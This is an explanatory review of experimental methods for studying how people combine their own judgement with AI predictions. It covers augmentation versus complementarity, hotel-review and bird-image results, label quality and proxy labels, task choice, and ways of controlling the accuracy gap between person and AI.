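# Experimental designs for studying how people combine their own judgement with AI predictions

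## What these experiments compare

Experiments on AI-assisted decision-making test whether people decide better when they can see an AI system's prediction. Psychologists, computer scientists and management researchers have run hundreds of them, on tasks such as diagnosing disease, approving loans and counting the jellybeans in a picture. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 100 papers and describes a simple, common arrangement in which the AI supplies a prediction or recommendation and the person makes the decision, either following the AI or ignoring it. Much of the interest comes from medicine, criminal justice and other fields where safety, law or ethics often rule out full automation and people working alone make mistakes that an AI might catch.

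In one such task, the participant reads a hotel review and judges whether a real guest wrote it. The experimenter already knows the correct answer, called the *ground truth*, and marks the participant's decision against it. The screen shows the AI's prediction, such as "deceptive", next to the review. This prediction is called the *advice*. The participant judges a series of reviews, and their score is the percentage they get right.

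To interpret the score people get with AI advice, the experimenter also needs to know how well people do on the same kind of review without it and how well the AI does alone. The experimenter can measure unaided performance by using a separate group who never see the advice, or by asking each participant for an answer before the advice appears. If the task has fixed answers, measuring the AI's performance takes little extra work, since the experimenter only has to mark its predictions as if they were final decisions.

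Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that reported all three scores. They write H for the human alone, AI for the AI alone and HAI for the two together, and with those letters the two outcomes that matter most are short to define:

- *augmentation*: HAI > H
- *complementarity*: HAI > max(H, AI)

Augmentation means that people do better with the AI than without it. Complementarity means that people with the AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this synergy, and they use "negative synergy" for a combination that does worse than either.

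### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two results from one study, in which people judged hotel reviews in one task and identified birds from photographs in the other.

| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone (H) | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone (AI) | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI (HAI) | 69% | 90% |
| Gain over the person alone | +14 points | +9 points |
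| Gain over the better of the two | −4 points | +9 points |

AI advice raised people's accuracy by 14 points on the hotel reviews and 9 points on the birds, so it looks more useful on the reviews if the only comparison is with unaided people. Comparing the same results with the AI's accuracy alone, 73%, reverses that order. On the reviews, people with advice scored 4 points lower than if they had copied the AI every time, while on the birds they scored 17 points higher than the AI.

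When people are better than the AI, max(H, AI) equals H, so any augmentation is also complementarity. When the AI is better, HAI scores between H and AI (between 55% and 73% for the reviews) count as augmentation but not complementarity. An experimenter who measures only H and HAI cannot tell which case applies.

Augmentation is also easy to get when the AI is more accurate than the participants. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that many studies have shown augmentation mainly for this reason, and that their participants could have improved just by always taking the AI's advice. They ask why a person should be involved at all in such cases, apart from legal and ethical reasons.

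Participants could have reached the hotel result without any skill in telling good advice from bad. Someone who copied the AI on a random 78% of the reviews and used their own judgement on the rest would average 0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55, which is 69%. Participants may not have done this, but their score is not evidence of anything more skilful. In the bird task, randomly mixing the answers of an 81% judge and a 73% judge would give an average between 73% and 81%, so to reach 90% people must have relied on the AI more where it was right than where it was wrong.

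Most published comparisons don't include a score for the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 comparisons between people with generative AI and people without it, and only 171 of them, about 9%, also measured the AI alone. This may be partly because generative AI often produces essays, plans or designs, which somebody has to grade. For the other 91%, nobody can tell whether people with AI did better than the AI would have alone.

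Augmentation is the right target in some settings. If the law requires a doctor or a judge to decide, a hospital, for example, needs to know whether its doctors do better with AI than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues also mention rare errors with very serious consequences. A person who catches a few of those may be worth having even if average accuracy drops a little. The AI-alone score is still worth reporting in these settings, because it shows how much of the available help people left unused.

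### Where the two results come from

In the original study, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three tasks (reviews, birds, or satellite images) and one of three conditions. In each task, one group had no AI, another saw the AI's predictions, and a third saw the predictions and, on 10 of the 30 items, a note on how badly the AI did on items of that type. The researchers call these notes behaviour descriptions.

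The researchers used mock predictions instead of a real AI, which let them fix how many errors each participant would see. The mock AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 items in one harder group and 1 of 5 in another. It was therefore right on 22 of 30 items, or 73%, in every task, which is why its score is the same for hotels and birds. The researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate.

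The 69% and the 90% appear to come from the people who also saw the notes. For the reviews, Cabrera and colleagues estimate that this group outscored the unaided group by 6 to 22 points, and the midpoint, 14, is exactly the difference between 55% and 69%. For the birds, the interval is 0 to 16 points, and the 9-point gain is close to its middle. Predictions without notes produced no significant overall improvement in any of the three tasks. The bird result is therefore evidence that people who are told where the AI fails can do better than they would alone and better than the AI, but it is weaker evidence about predictions given without notes. It is also fairly fragile, because each group had only about 25 people and the interval extends down to zero.

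The notes affected accuracy on the harder items. One group of bird photographs showed red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers, which the mock AI nearly always mixed up. People who saw only the AI's predictions did worse on these photographs than people with no AI, because they could tell the two birds apart on their own but followed the wrong predictions instead. People who also had the warning in the notes kept to the right answer.

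The same kind of warning did not help participants on the hotel reviews it referred to. This is surprising because a review is either truthful or deceptive, so if the AI is right on only one in five reviews of a certain type, choosing the opposite of its prediction is right on four in five. A participant who copied the AI on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed it on the 10 that carried a note would have got 19 of the first group and 7 of the second right. That is 26 out of 30, or 87%, without reading any reviews. Participants averaged 69%. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

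Steyvers and Kumar distinguish two ways in which complementarity can fail. Sometimes the potential is missing, because the person is mostly right on cases that the AI also gets right, or because one of the two is so much better that the other has nothing to add. At other times the potential exists but people do not exploit it, because they follow the AI on the wrong cases. The 87% helps to identify the hotel review task as the second kind of failure for the group with the notes.

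Vaccaro and colleagues explain the contrast more broadly, hypothesising that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to believe it. That would explain why people gain from advice on birds but lose to the AI on reviews. The hypothesis is plausible, but the satellite image results fit it badly. Unaided people scored around 90% on those images against the AI's 73%, a wider lead than on the birds, yet neither the advice nor the notes produced a detectable gain in overall accuracy. Cabrera and colleagues think there was too little room left for improvement. That may well be right, but it means that being better than the AI does not guarantee a gain from working with it.

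These comparisons largely concern *reliance*, which is what a person does with advice, measured by whether or how far the final decision follows it. *Trust* is an attitude towards the AI, usually measured by questionnaire. Lee and See stress in *Trust in automation* that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust a machine but not have time to switch it on.

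### Older research behind the design

Researchers were comparing human judgement with mechanical prediction long before modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about whether clinicians forecast people's behaviour better by weighing the evidence in their heads or by putting it into a formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared the two methods, and concluded that they strongly favoured the formula. Grove (2005), in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, reviewed Meehl's work and judged that the conclusion had held up well.

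Meehl also described a case in which the person should do better than the formula. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. A sensible person would then disregard the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have shaped it. "Broken leg" has become shorthand for decisive information that a person has and a model lacks. Such information is one clear route to complementarity, but people have to recognise it. If they also override the formula for less decisive information, they may do worse than the formula alone.

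Meehl compared people with formulas, while engineers and psychologists who studied automation looked at people working alongside machines in cockpits, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three ways this goes wrong. Misuse is relying too much on automation, as when an operator stops monitoring a system that then fails. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They attribute much of it to false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Abuse is automating a job without regard for how this affects the people left running it. Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected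 automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Experimenters now use the terms *over-reliance* and *under-reliance* to mean that people follow advice too often or too seldom by some stated standard, the simplest being whether the advice was right.

Many current experiments take their procedure from research on advice between people. Researchers usually trace this procedure to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). In a standard judge-advisor experiment, one participant, the judge, estimates something such as the distance between two cities, then sees an advisor's estimate and may revise their own. The experimenter compares the judge's two answers to see how far the advice moved them. An algorithm can replace the human advisor with very little change to the procedure, but findings about human advisors may not apply to algorithms.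 Baines, Dalal and colleagues wrote their review, *Advice from artificial intelligence*, because there was plenty of research on human advisors but nobody had yet compared advice from AI with advice from people across disciplines.

### Why run an experiment at all

Studying people who already use AI at work would be cheaper than running an experiment, but the results can mislead because people choose when to use it. Suppose doctors working alone are right on 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and an AI adds 5 percentage points to both. Out of 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones, the doctors consult the AI on 20 easy cases and 80 hard ones. They get 71 of these 100 cases right (19 easy and 52 hard), compared with 84 of the 100 they handle alone (72 easy and 12 hard). Comparing the two totals makes the AI appear to lower accuracy by 13 percentage points, although it raises accuracy by 5 points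 on both kinds of case.

An analyst could correct for difficulty, but only as far as the records capture it, and doctors who like using AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Randomly assigning who sees the advice deals with both problems. The groups then differ only by chance in skill and in the cases they face, so a large enough gap in their scores can be attributed to the advice. Differences between published experiments are harder to attribute to a single feature, because studies that differ in one feature usually differ in several. For that reason, in the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues treat patterns across studies as hypotheses to test in controlled experiments.

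Records of real use also don't show what the person would have decided alone. If a radiologist and an AI both report a tumour, the radiologist may have followed the AI or may have already seen the tumour, and the final report would be the same. Experiments can measure unaided decisions on average by including a group that works without the AI, or case by case by asking each participant for a judgement before showing them the AI's prediction.

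Finally, experimenters can create situations that researchers observing a workplace would have to wait for. Cabrera and colleagues set the AI in advance to be wrong on four out of five woodpeckers, and so found that bad advice can make people worse at something they could do unaided. A hospital cannot run a similar test by planting wrong diagnoses among its patients to see which doctors notice.

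## Choosing a task with a known right answer

Every score in these experiments depends on the ground truth, so the task must have answers that are already established. Lai and colleagues found that researchers tend to pick tasks for which a dataset exists. Many studies ask participants to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, because there are popular datasets on that question, while few look at hiring, where data are scarce. Using an existing dataset saves work, but some of its answers may be wrong, and others may address a different question from the one participants have in mind.

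### Where the answers come from

Labels are rarely wrong when the experimenter builds the answer into the task. Someone who puts 400 jellybeans in a jar knows the count, and a program that generates a maze can compute the shortest way out. But these tasks usually have little in common with decisions that matter, so the results may not carry over. Some perceptual tasks have answers that are nearly as reliable. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants looked at 160 photographs and gave the probability that the person in each was over 21 when it was taken. The answer follows from the person's date of birth and the date of the photograph, so it is right if both were recorded correctly.

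Fact-checking experiments rely on curated labels, which people assign after looking for evidence. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used database of 87,026 claims. One annotator wrote each claim from a Wikipedia passage or table, and a different annotator searched Wikipedia and marked it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. When several annotators checked the same claim, their agreement was 0.65, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.92 when they had picked identical evidence, so most of the disagreement came from the search for evidence. Annotators also miscounted table cells and overlooked single false details in long claims. Some labels depend on judgement. For example, "Shakira is Canadian" counts as refuted because Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, although the article doesn't rule out a second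 nationality.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, chose FEVEROUS, a database of claims, for an experiment because untrained participants can understand the task and accuracy is easy to measure. They first removed claims without enough information, claims with language errors and claims whose truth changes over time, such as a person's age. They then checked 50 of the remaining claims. They disagreed with three labels and could not settle another three, so 12% were doubtful, though a sample of 50 gives only a rough figure. *FEVER* (2018), which describes an older database, reports that its creators checked 227 examples and found 91.2% correctly annotated. It seems reasonable to expect about one label in ten to be doubtful in this kind of data.

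How much this matters depends on which labels are wrong. Suppose a share *e* of the labels on a true-or-false task are wrong at random. A judge whose real accuracy is *p* will then score

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If 6% of labels are wrong at random, a judge who is right 95% of the time scores 89.6%, and one who is right 85% of the time scores 80.8%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.8, but their ranking stays the same. Errors that cluster on hard items do more damage. If the annotator missed a false detail in a long claim, a participant who finds it is marked wrong and one who misses it is marked right.

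Researchers can reduce these errors by narrowing the question. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports experiments on checking single AI-written sentences instead of whole responses, because good labels were easier to collect for sentences. Researchers can also select items by hand. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) kept fact-checking items whose intermediate reasoning steps were sound, then used five true and five false ones. The balance matters because a participant who always answered "true" would score 65.4% on the cleaned database of Agarwal and colleagues, where that share of the statements is true.

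Later outcomes provide a third kind of label. An experimenter can show participants a past defendant's file and check their prediction against police records, or ask for a forecast and wait. Some of the studies that Lai and colleagues surveyed count any re-arrest within two years as recidivism, some count only a re-arrest for a violent crime, and some include failing to appear in court. Courts also see these outcomes only for defendants they release. Nobody can look up the answer to a forecast beforehand, but luck affects the score. If an event follows a certain set of signs 70% of the time, the best possible forecaster will predict it whenever those signs appear and be wrong 30% of the time.

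For medical images, the experimenter can take the right answer from a consensus of several specialists or from a definitive test such as a biopsy. A consensus improves on a single specialist only if the specialists make different mistakes. If three radiologists are each right on 80% of images and err independently, the majority is right on about 90%. If all three miss the same faint tumours, the majority is still right on only 80%, and an AI that spots one of those tumours is marked wrong. A doctor who accepts the AI's correct advice then appears to over-rely on it. Biopsies avoid this problem, but doctors usually order one only when something already looks suspicious, so the images with biopsy results are not a typical sample.

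### When the label is not what the decision-maker cares about

A label can be accurate but record something other than what the decision-maker cares about. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant worries about danger to the public, and re-arrest is only indirect evidence of that, because police miss crimes and arrest innocent people. Re-arrest is a *proxy label*, a recorded outcome that stands in for one that nobody recorded.

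Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, argue that proxy labels can make sensible decisions look like failures of reliance. AI tools often rate young defendants as high risk because youth is associated with re-arrest. Judges sometimes override the rating because they consider young people less culpable. An experimenter who scores the judges against re-arrest would call this under-reliance. The paper's other example is a child welfare tool in Allegheny County that predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Social workers have reported overriding it partly because they are assessing whether the child is in danger now.

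In a hypothetical study, participants read the files of past defendants, all of whom the court released. The AI correctly predicts re-arrest for 60 of them, but 40 of those arrests were for trivial offences. A participant who cares only about serious crime rejects the advice in those 40 cases. The experimenter records under-reliance on two-thirds of the AI's correct warnings, although the participant made no mistake by their own standard. Over-reliance can also be an artefact. If the AI warns about someone who went on to commit a robbery but was never caught, the experimenter records over-reliance when a participant heeds the warning.

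Telling participants to predict only re-arrest makes the scoring fair, but it also makes the task narrower than the one judges perform.

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, analyse the problem with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The AI bases its prediction on recorded information, X. The person can also use information that the AI lacks, Z. Together they produce a decision, D. The person cares about an outcome, Y\*, while the dataset contains a proxy for it, Y. A systematic gap between Y\* and Y, which they call outcome measurement error, can arise in any task. Four more problems arise only when an arrow runs from D to the outcomes, which means that the decision changes what happens:

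- *Intervention effects*: past decisions altered the outcomes in the data.
- *Selective labels*: the data contain outcomes for only some of the possible decisions.
- *Selection bias*: past decision-makers treated some groups differently, so the data over-represent or under-represent them.
- *Confounding*: something missing from the data influenced both the past decision and the outcome.

When people estimate how many jellybeans are in a jar, their answers don't change the number. Guerdan and colleagues discuss one such experiment, in which researchers delayed the algorithm's estimate to see whether people would then count better. But when a school uses an AI to decide which pupils need tutoring, the decision can change the outcome. Suppose the AI predicts that a pupil will fail, the teacher believes it and arranges tutoring, and the pupil passes. In the records, the prediction looks wrong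 and the teacher seems to have over-relied on it, although the pupil may have passed only because the teacher acted on it.

Of the 72 experiments Guerdan and colleagues reviewed, 66 assumed that the label was the outcome of interest, that the person and the AI saw the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. None of the 72 manipulated intervention effects. The experiments' results therefore apply most safely to tasks that resemble jellybean counting. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend a quick check called the Oracle Test, which researchers can run before choosing a dataset. They imagine an AI that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry them about using it. Nothing would worry them if the AI were counting jellybeans, but if it were predicting re-arrest, they would still worry about whether courts should base their decisions on arrests at all.

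### What makes complementarity possible

Even with perfect labels, a task cannot show complementarity unless the person can contribute something the AI lacks. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) says this contribution usually comes from a difference in information or capability. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites a longer list that adds different objectives and different models of the world. Differences in information are the easiest to create in a laboratory. In a house-price experiment that Guerdan and colleagues describe, the researchers trained the AI on five of the eight facts about each house but showed participants all eight.

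The best way to combine human and machine judgements also depends on how much their information overlaps. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) reports simulations in which two regression models, one representing the person and the other the machine, learned from partly shared information. As the overlap grew, blending both judgements on a single case helped less, and relying on different judges for different cases helped more.

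Different information helps because it leads to different errors. Suppose a person and an AI are each right on 75% of true-or-false questions. If they fail on the same questions, nobody can do better than 75% by choosing between their answers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, of questions, so a perfect chooser would reach about 94%. If they are never wrong together, a perfect chooser would reach 100%. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove that when the two sides' errors are negatively correlated, a decision-maker who is unsure how good each source is can still find strategies that guarantee an improvement on average.

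*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) shows that a person and an AI can complement each other even when both find the same cases hard. Suppose half the cases are hard. The person gets 10% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones wrong, and the AI gets 2% and 30% wrong. Their overall error rates are 15% and 16%, but using the AI for easy cases and the person for hard ones lowers the rate to 11%.

Fact-checking did well on this criterion in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues compared unaided participants' probability judgements with those of GPT-4o, the AI in their study. The correlation was only 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones, so the participants and GPT-4o mostly made different mistakes.

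Finally, neither the people nor the AI should be close to 100% accurate on their own. If the AI is right on 98% of items, combining its predictions with human judgement can add at most 2 percentage points, and a few wrong labels would hide the gain. The satellite images in Cabrera and colleagues' study had a milder version of this problem, because unaided people were already right on around 90% of them.

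### How better AI removes tasks

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives the range of AI capability in which a person and an AI can do better together than either would alone (complementarity), given that people use advice imperfectly. Above this range, the AI does better without the person. Below it, the AI's advice does more harm than good, although this lower limit disappears if the person's and the AI's information overlaps by less than half. The range narrows as the overlap grows. As AI improves, a suitable task can therefore become useless within a few years, even if the task and the participants stay the same.

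This seems to be happening to FEVEROUS. GPT-4o, without internet access, classified 73.3% of the statements correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, reached 86.4% with web search. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the best division of labour with each model, where the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest after seeing its assessment. With GPT-4o, people would handle 45.5% of statements, and overall accuracy would be 2.3 points higher than the AI's alone. With Sol, they would handle 13.9%, and the gain would be negligible. These are projections from how participants responded to GPT-4o's assessments in 2024, and nobody has tested them with new participants, but it is very likely that people have less to add when the AI is more accurate.

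Label errors also matter more as the AI improves. The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database, and judged the label wrong or ambiguous in 12 cases and Sol wrong in 8. If those 20 are typical, about 8 points of Sol's 13.6% error rate come from wrong or ambiguous labels and 5 from real mistakes. The researchers take their audits to mean that very few labels are wrong. That was reasonable when the AI misjudged more than a quarter of the statements, but it is less so now. An experiment that paired people with Sol would record many cases of over-reliance in which the AI's advice was correct and the participant was right to follow it.

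Another risk of public datasets is that an AI with web access may find the answers. Participants may also consult their own AI. Agarwal and colleagues recruited through Prolific, and they cite surveys from around the time of their experiment in which fewer than 10% of Prolific workers said they frequently used AI there. Those surveys are now old, so researchers may need to check whether a group recruited online to work "without AI" is using it.

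Researchers can keep an old task usable by withholding tools from the AI, adding noise to images or inventing the AI's predictions, as Cabrera and colleagues did. These methods work well for studying how people handle bad advice, but they provide little evidence on whether a person should be involved at all if a much better AI is available.

### Guessing the AI's answer

Some researchers avoid the problem of ground truth by asking participants to predict the AI's output, which the experimenter always has. Researchers who study explanations of AI predictions have often used this as a *proxy task* (a stand-in for the real activity, rather than for the outcome). They assume that explanations that help people predict an AI's output will also help them decide when to believe it.

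Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested that assumption with 24 photographs of meals. For each meal, the question was whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and gave one of two kinds of explanation. *Inductive* explanations showed four plates that the AI classed as similar, and *deductive* ones listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Both kinds could reveal a mistake, such as identifying churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

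In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and guessed the AI's answer. In the other, 102 different people judged the fat content themselves: 18 without AI, 19 with only its recommendation, and 65 with its recommendation and an explanation. Those 65 saw two kinds of explanation, each for half of the meals.

| | Inductive | Deductive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing the AI: correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
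| Guessing the AI: participants who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding with the AI: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding with the AI: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding with the AI: participants who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

Someone who ran only the guessing experiment would conclude that the two kinds work equally well and that people prefer the inductive kind. But when people made real decisions, the inductive kind was much better at helping them reject bad advice, and they preferred the other kind. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

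Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. People have to study the AI's explanation to guess its answer, but when they judge a meal they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. Participants in the guessing experiment rated the deductive explanations as more demanding, so people may be more likely to skip those. In a small follow-up, 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, which forces attention. Eight preferred the inductive explanations, as in the guessing experiment, which fits this account. The account is plausible but not proven, because the researchers did not ask about mental demand in the decision experiment.

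The meal task is also poorly suited to finding complementarity. People without AI scored 46% on a yes-or-no question, no better than chance, and people given explanations scored 74%, about the same as the AI alone.

### Common tasks and what they are good for

Lai and colleagues suggest comparing tasks by their stakes, the expertise they need, how subjective they are, and whether the truth comes from human judgement or an outside process. Researchers often describe tasks by field, such as law or medicine, but Lai and colleagues point out that medicine includes both diagnosing cancer and annotating clinical notes. When the truth comes from human judgement, as in recognising objects in photographs, people are already nearly as accurate as they can be, and AI advice mostly helps them correct mistakes caused by inattention. A common weakness is recruiting laypeople for studies of legal or medical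 decisions, since they may not respond to advice as judges and doctors do.

| Task | Good for | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting, mazes, ages in photographs | Isolating how people react to advice | Low stakes, little resemblance to real work |
| Fact-checking | Studying how advice affects effort, since researchers can log time and searches | AI is improving quickly |
| Re-arrest, loan default | Problems where people may miss patterns that an AI can find | Proxy labels |
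| House prices | Giving people information that the AI lacks | A sale price may not match what a buyer thinks a house is worth |
| Forecasts | Keeping the answer from everyone until it happens | Long waits, and luck |
| Medical images | Testing professionals on decisions they really make | Scarce participants, disputed labels |
| Toxic comments, music recommendations | Studying preferences and disagreement | Accuracy may have no clear meaning |

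## Controlling difficulty and the accuracy gap between person and AI

After choosing a task, researchers have to decide how hard to make it for the person and, separately, for the AI. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, gave distorted photographs to people and to five image classifiers (programs that name the object in a picture). Some photographs of cats were easy for all six people who saw them, but at least four of the classifiers got them wrong. For some photographs of ovens, at least four classifiers were right, but at most one person in six got them right.

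An experimenter who sets only a general level of difficulty does not control the gap between the person's average accuracy and the AI's, or how often the two fail on the same items.

### Matching the AI's accuracy to people's

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier results in which the AI outperformed people, usually by a wide margin. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI, while the AI alone spotted them 87% of the time. In all eight, the AI alone did better than the person and AI together. The researchers suspected that a large gap was part of the reason, because a much weaker partner may have few chances to correct the stronger one.

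The researchers therefore tried to make people and the AI about equally accurate. In pilot studies, people working without the AI correctly identified reviews as positive or negative 87% of the time for beer and 85% for books. The researchers then picked 50 clear-cut beer reviews and 50 clear-cut book reviews so that the AI was right on 84% of them. They also used 20 logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and pilot participants 67%. For the review tasks, they paid participants 5 cents per correct answer and a bonus for scoring above 90%, which nobody could earn just by copying the AI.

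About 100 people took part in each condition. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, 5 points more than the AI alone. On all three tasks, people in every condition with AI advice were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further (88% on beer reviews) and tended to make people accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Other researchers have since compared these scores with those people could have achieved by making the best possible use of the advice.

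The gains varied a lot, even though the researchers had matched the average accuracy of people and the AI on every task. Advice raised accuracy by about 20% of its original level on the LSAT questions, but by only about 2% on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues found that few book reviews were both hard for people and easy for the AI, so the AI had little to add. Matching average accuracy does not control which items people and the AI each get wrong.

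It also limits what an experiment can show about bad advice. An AI that is right on 84% of 50 reviews is wrong on only eight, so the beer experiment's findings about how people respond to wrong predictions rest on those eight reviews, however many people read them.

### Choosing items from pilot data

Experimenters can also use a pilot to pick individual items that people find hard. The risk is *regression to the mean*: items with extreme scores in one sample usually have less extreme scores in the next. Suppose ten people each answer 200 pilot items, and every item is one that 70% of people get right. By chance, about 30 of the items will have five or fewer correct answers. These items will look hard, with a pilot average of about 46%, but a new group of participants will score about 70% on them. Real items differ in difficulty, so the increase is usually smaller, but it can still close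 the accuracy gap between person and AI that the experimenter meant to create.

The usual remedy is to test the chosen items again on new people, or to measure unaided accuracy within the main experiment. Bansal and colleagues measured it in the main experiment and found 82% accuracy on beer reviews, 5 points below the pilot figure. Regression to the mean may not be the cause, since they chose the final reviews after measuring people's accuracy, but the drop shows why a pilot score is not a reliable baseline.

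The AI's accuracy is easier to control than the person's. If an experimenter stores the AI's predictions and shows the same ones in the main study, its accuracy on those items cannot change. An invented AI, like the one Cabrera and colleagues used, gives the experimenter even more control.

### Making advice harder or easier to check

Making a task harder can change how people treat advice as well as how accurate they are. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of solving a problem themselves, the effort of checking the AI's answer, and the risk of accepting it unchecked. They suggest that explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in many earlier experiments because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone answering a question about a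 passage may find the AI's written argument as tiring to read as the passage.

Five experiments tested this idea with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of mazes. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong advice about as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, explanations reduced this over-reliance, and reduced it more when they were easier to follow. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer paid more.

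These results complicate comparisons of reliance on easy and hard items. Hard items lower people's unaided accuracy, which gives them a better reason to follow the AI, but they also change how much work an explanation saves. The maze pattern also does not hold everywhere. With explanations that point to the features behind a prediction, over-reliance has fallen for easy decisions but not for hard ones. This may be because people can check a suggested route by following it, whereas a list of influential features does not show whether the prediction is right.

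### Estimating difficulty and ability together

A raw percentage mixes the difficulty of the items with the ability of the people who happened to answer them. *Item-response models*, which psychologists developed for educational and psychological tests, estimate the two together. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024), which compares people and AI systems on the same questions, gives the basic formula:

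P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

Here *s* is the person's skill and *d* is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. Someone with a skill of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0, 50% for difficulty 1, and 12% for difficulty 3. This is the Rasch model, which *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes as the simplest of the family. It lets researchers compare people who answered different items. Fitting it with Bayesian methods also pulls extreme estimates based on few answers towards the average, which reduces the pilot problem.

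The simple version gives each item only one difficulty, so the items that are hardest for people must also be hardest for the AI. It therefore cannot account for the cat and oven photographs. *Do great minds think alike?* also describes a version in which each question draws on several skills to different degrees. Researchers could instead estimate one difficulty for people and another for the AI.

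Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, extended the approach to people working with AI. They gave 667 people reasoning tasks with and without an AI assistant, and estimated each person's ability to work alone and their ability to work with the AI, adjusting for task difficulty. The two abilities were distinct. People who were better at inferring what others know did better with the AI, but not alone. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. People with low solo ability gained most, although those with high ability still scored highest.

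Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but gains measured against people working alone are usually called augmentation. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues more generally that comparing people with and without AI cannot show whether the AI added to their knowledge or replaced it.

In experiments with chatbots, the AI's accuracy when answering alone may also be a poor guide to the accuracy gap. *ChatBench* collected answers to 396 test questions from people alone, two language models alone, and people chatting with those models. It found that a model's accuracy when answering alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it. A chatbot's answers depend partly on what people ask, so experimenters can't set its accuracy in advance as they can with a stored prediction.

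### ImageNet-16H

Steyvers and colleagues built a dataset in which they could vary both the general difficulty and the accuracy gap between people and AI. They took 1,200 photographs, 75 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven, and distorted each one with four levels of *phase noise* to make 4,800 images. A photograph can be broken down into wave patterns of light and dark, and phase noise shifts each wave by a random amount, up to 80, 95, 110 or 125 degrees, which makes shapes harder to make out. Each of 145 people classified 200 images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, which gave at least six human answers per image.

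Noise makes the images harder for both people and classifiers. To change the classifiers' accuracy without changing people's, the researchers retrained the classifiers on noisy images. They made four versions of each of five well-known classifiers (AlexNet, DenseNet161, GoogLeNet, ResNet152 and VGG-19): one with no retraining, and others retrained for less than one full pass through the images, one full pass, and ten passes. After one pass, people were more accurate than the classifiers at the lowest noise level, but most of the classifiers were more accurate than people at the highest.

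These classifiers were designed in the 2010s, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what AI can do now. The method is still useful, because an experimenter could tune a modern system in the same way and reuse the human answers.

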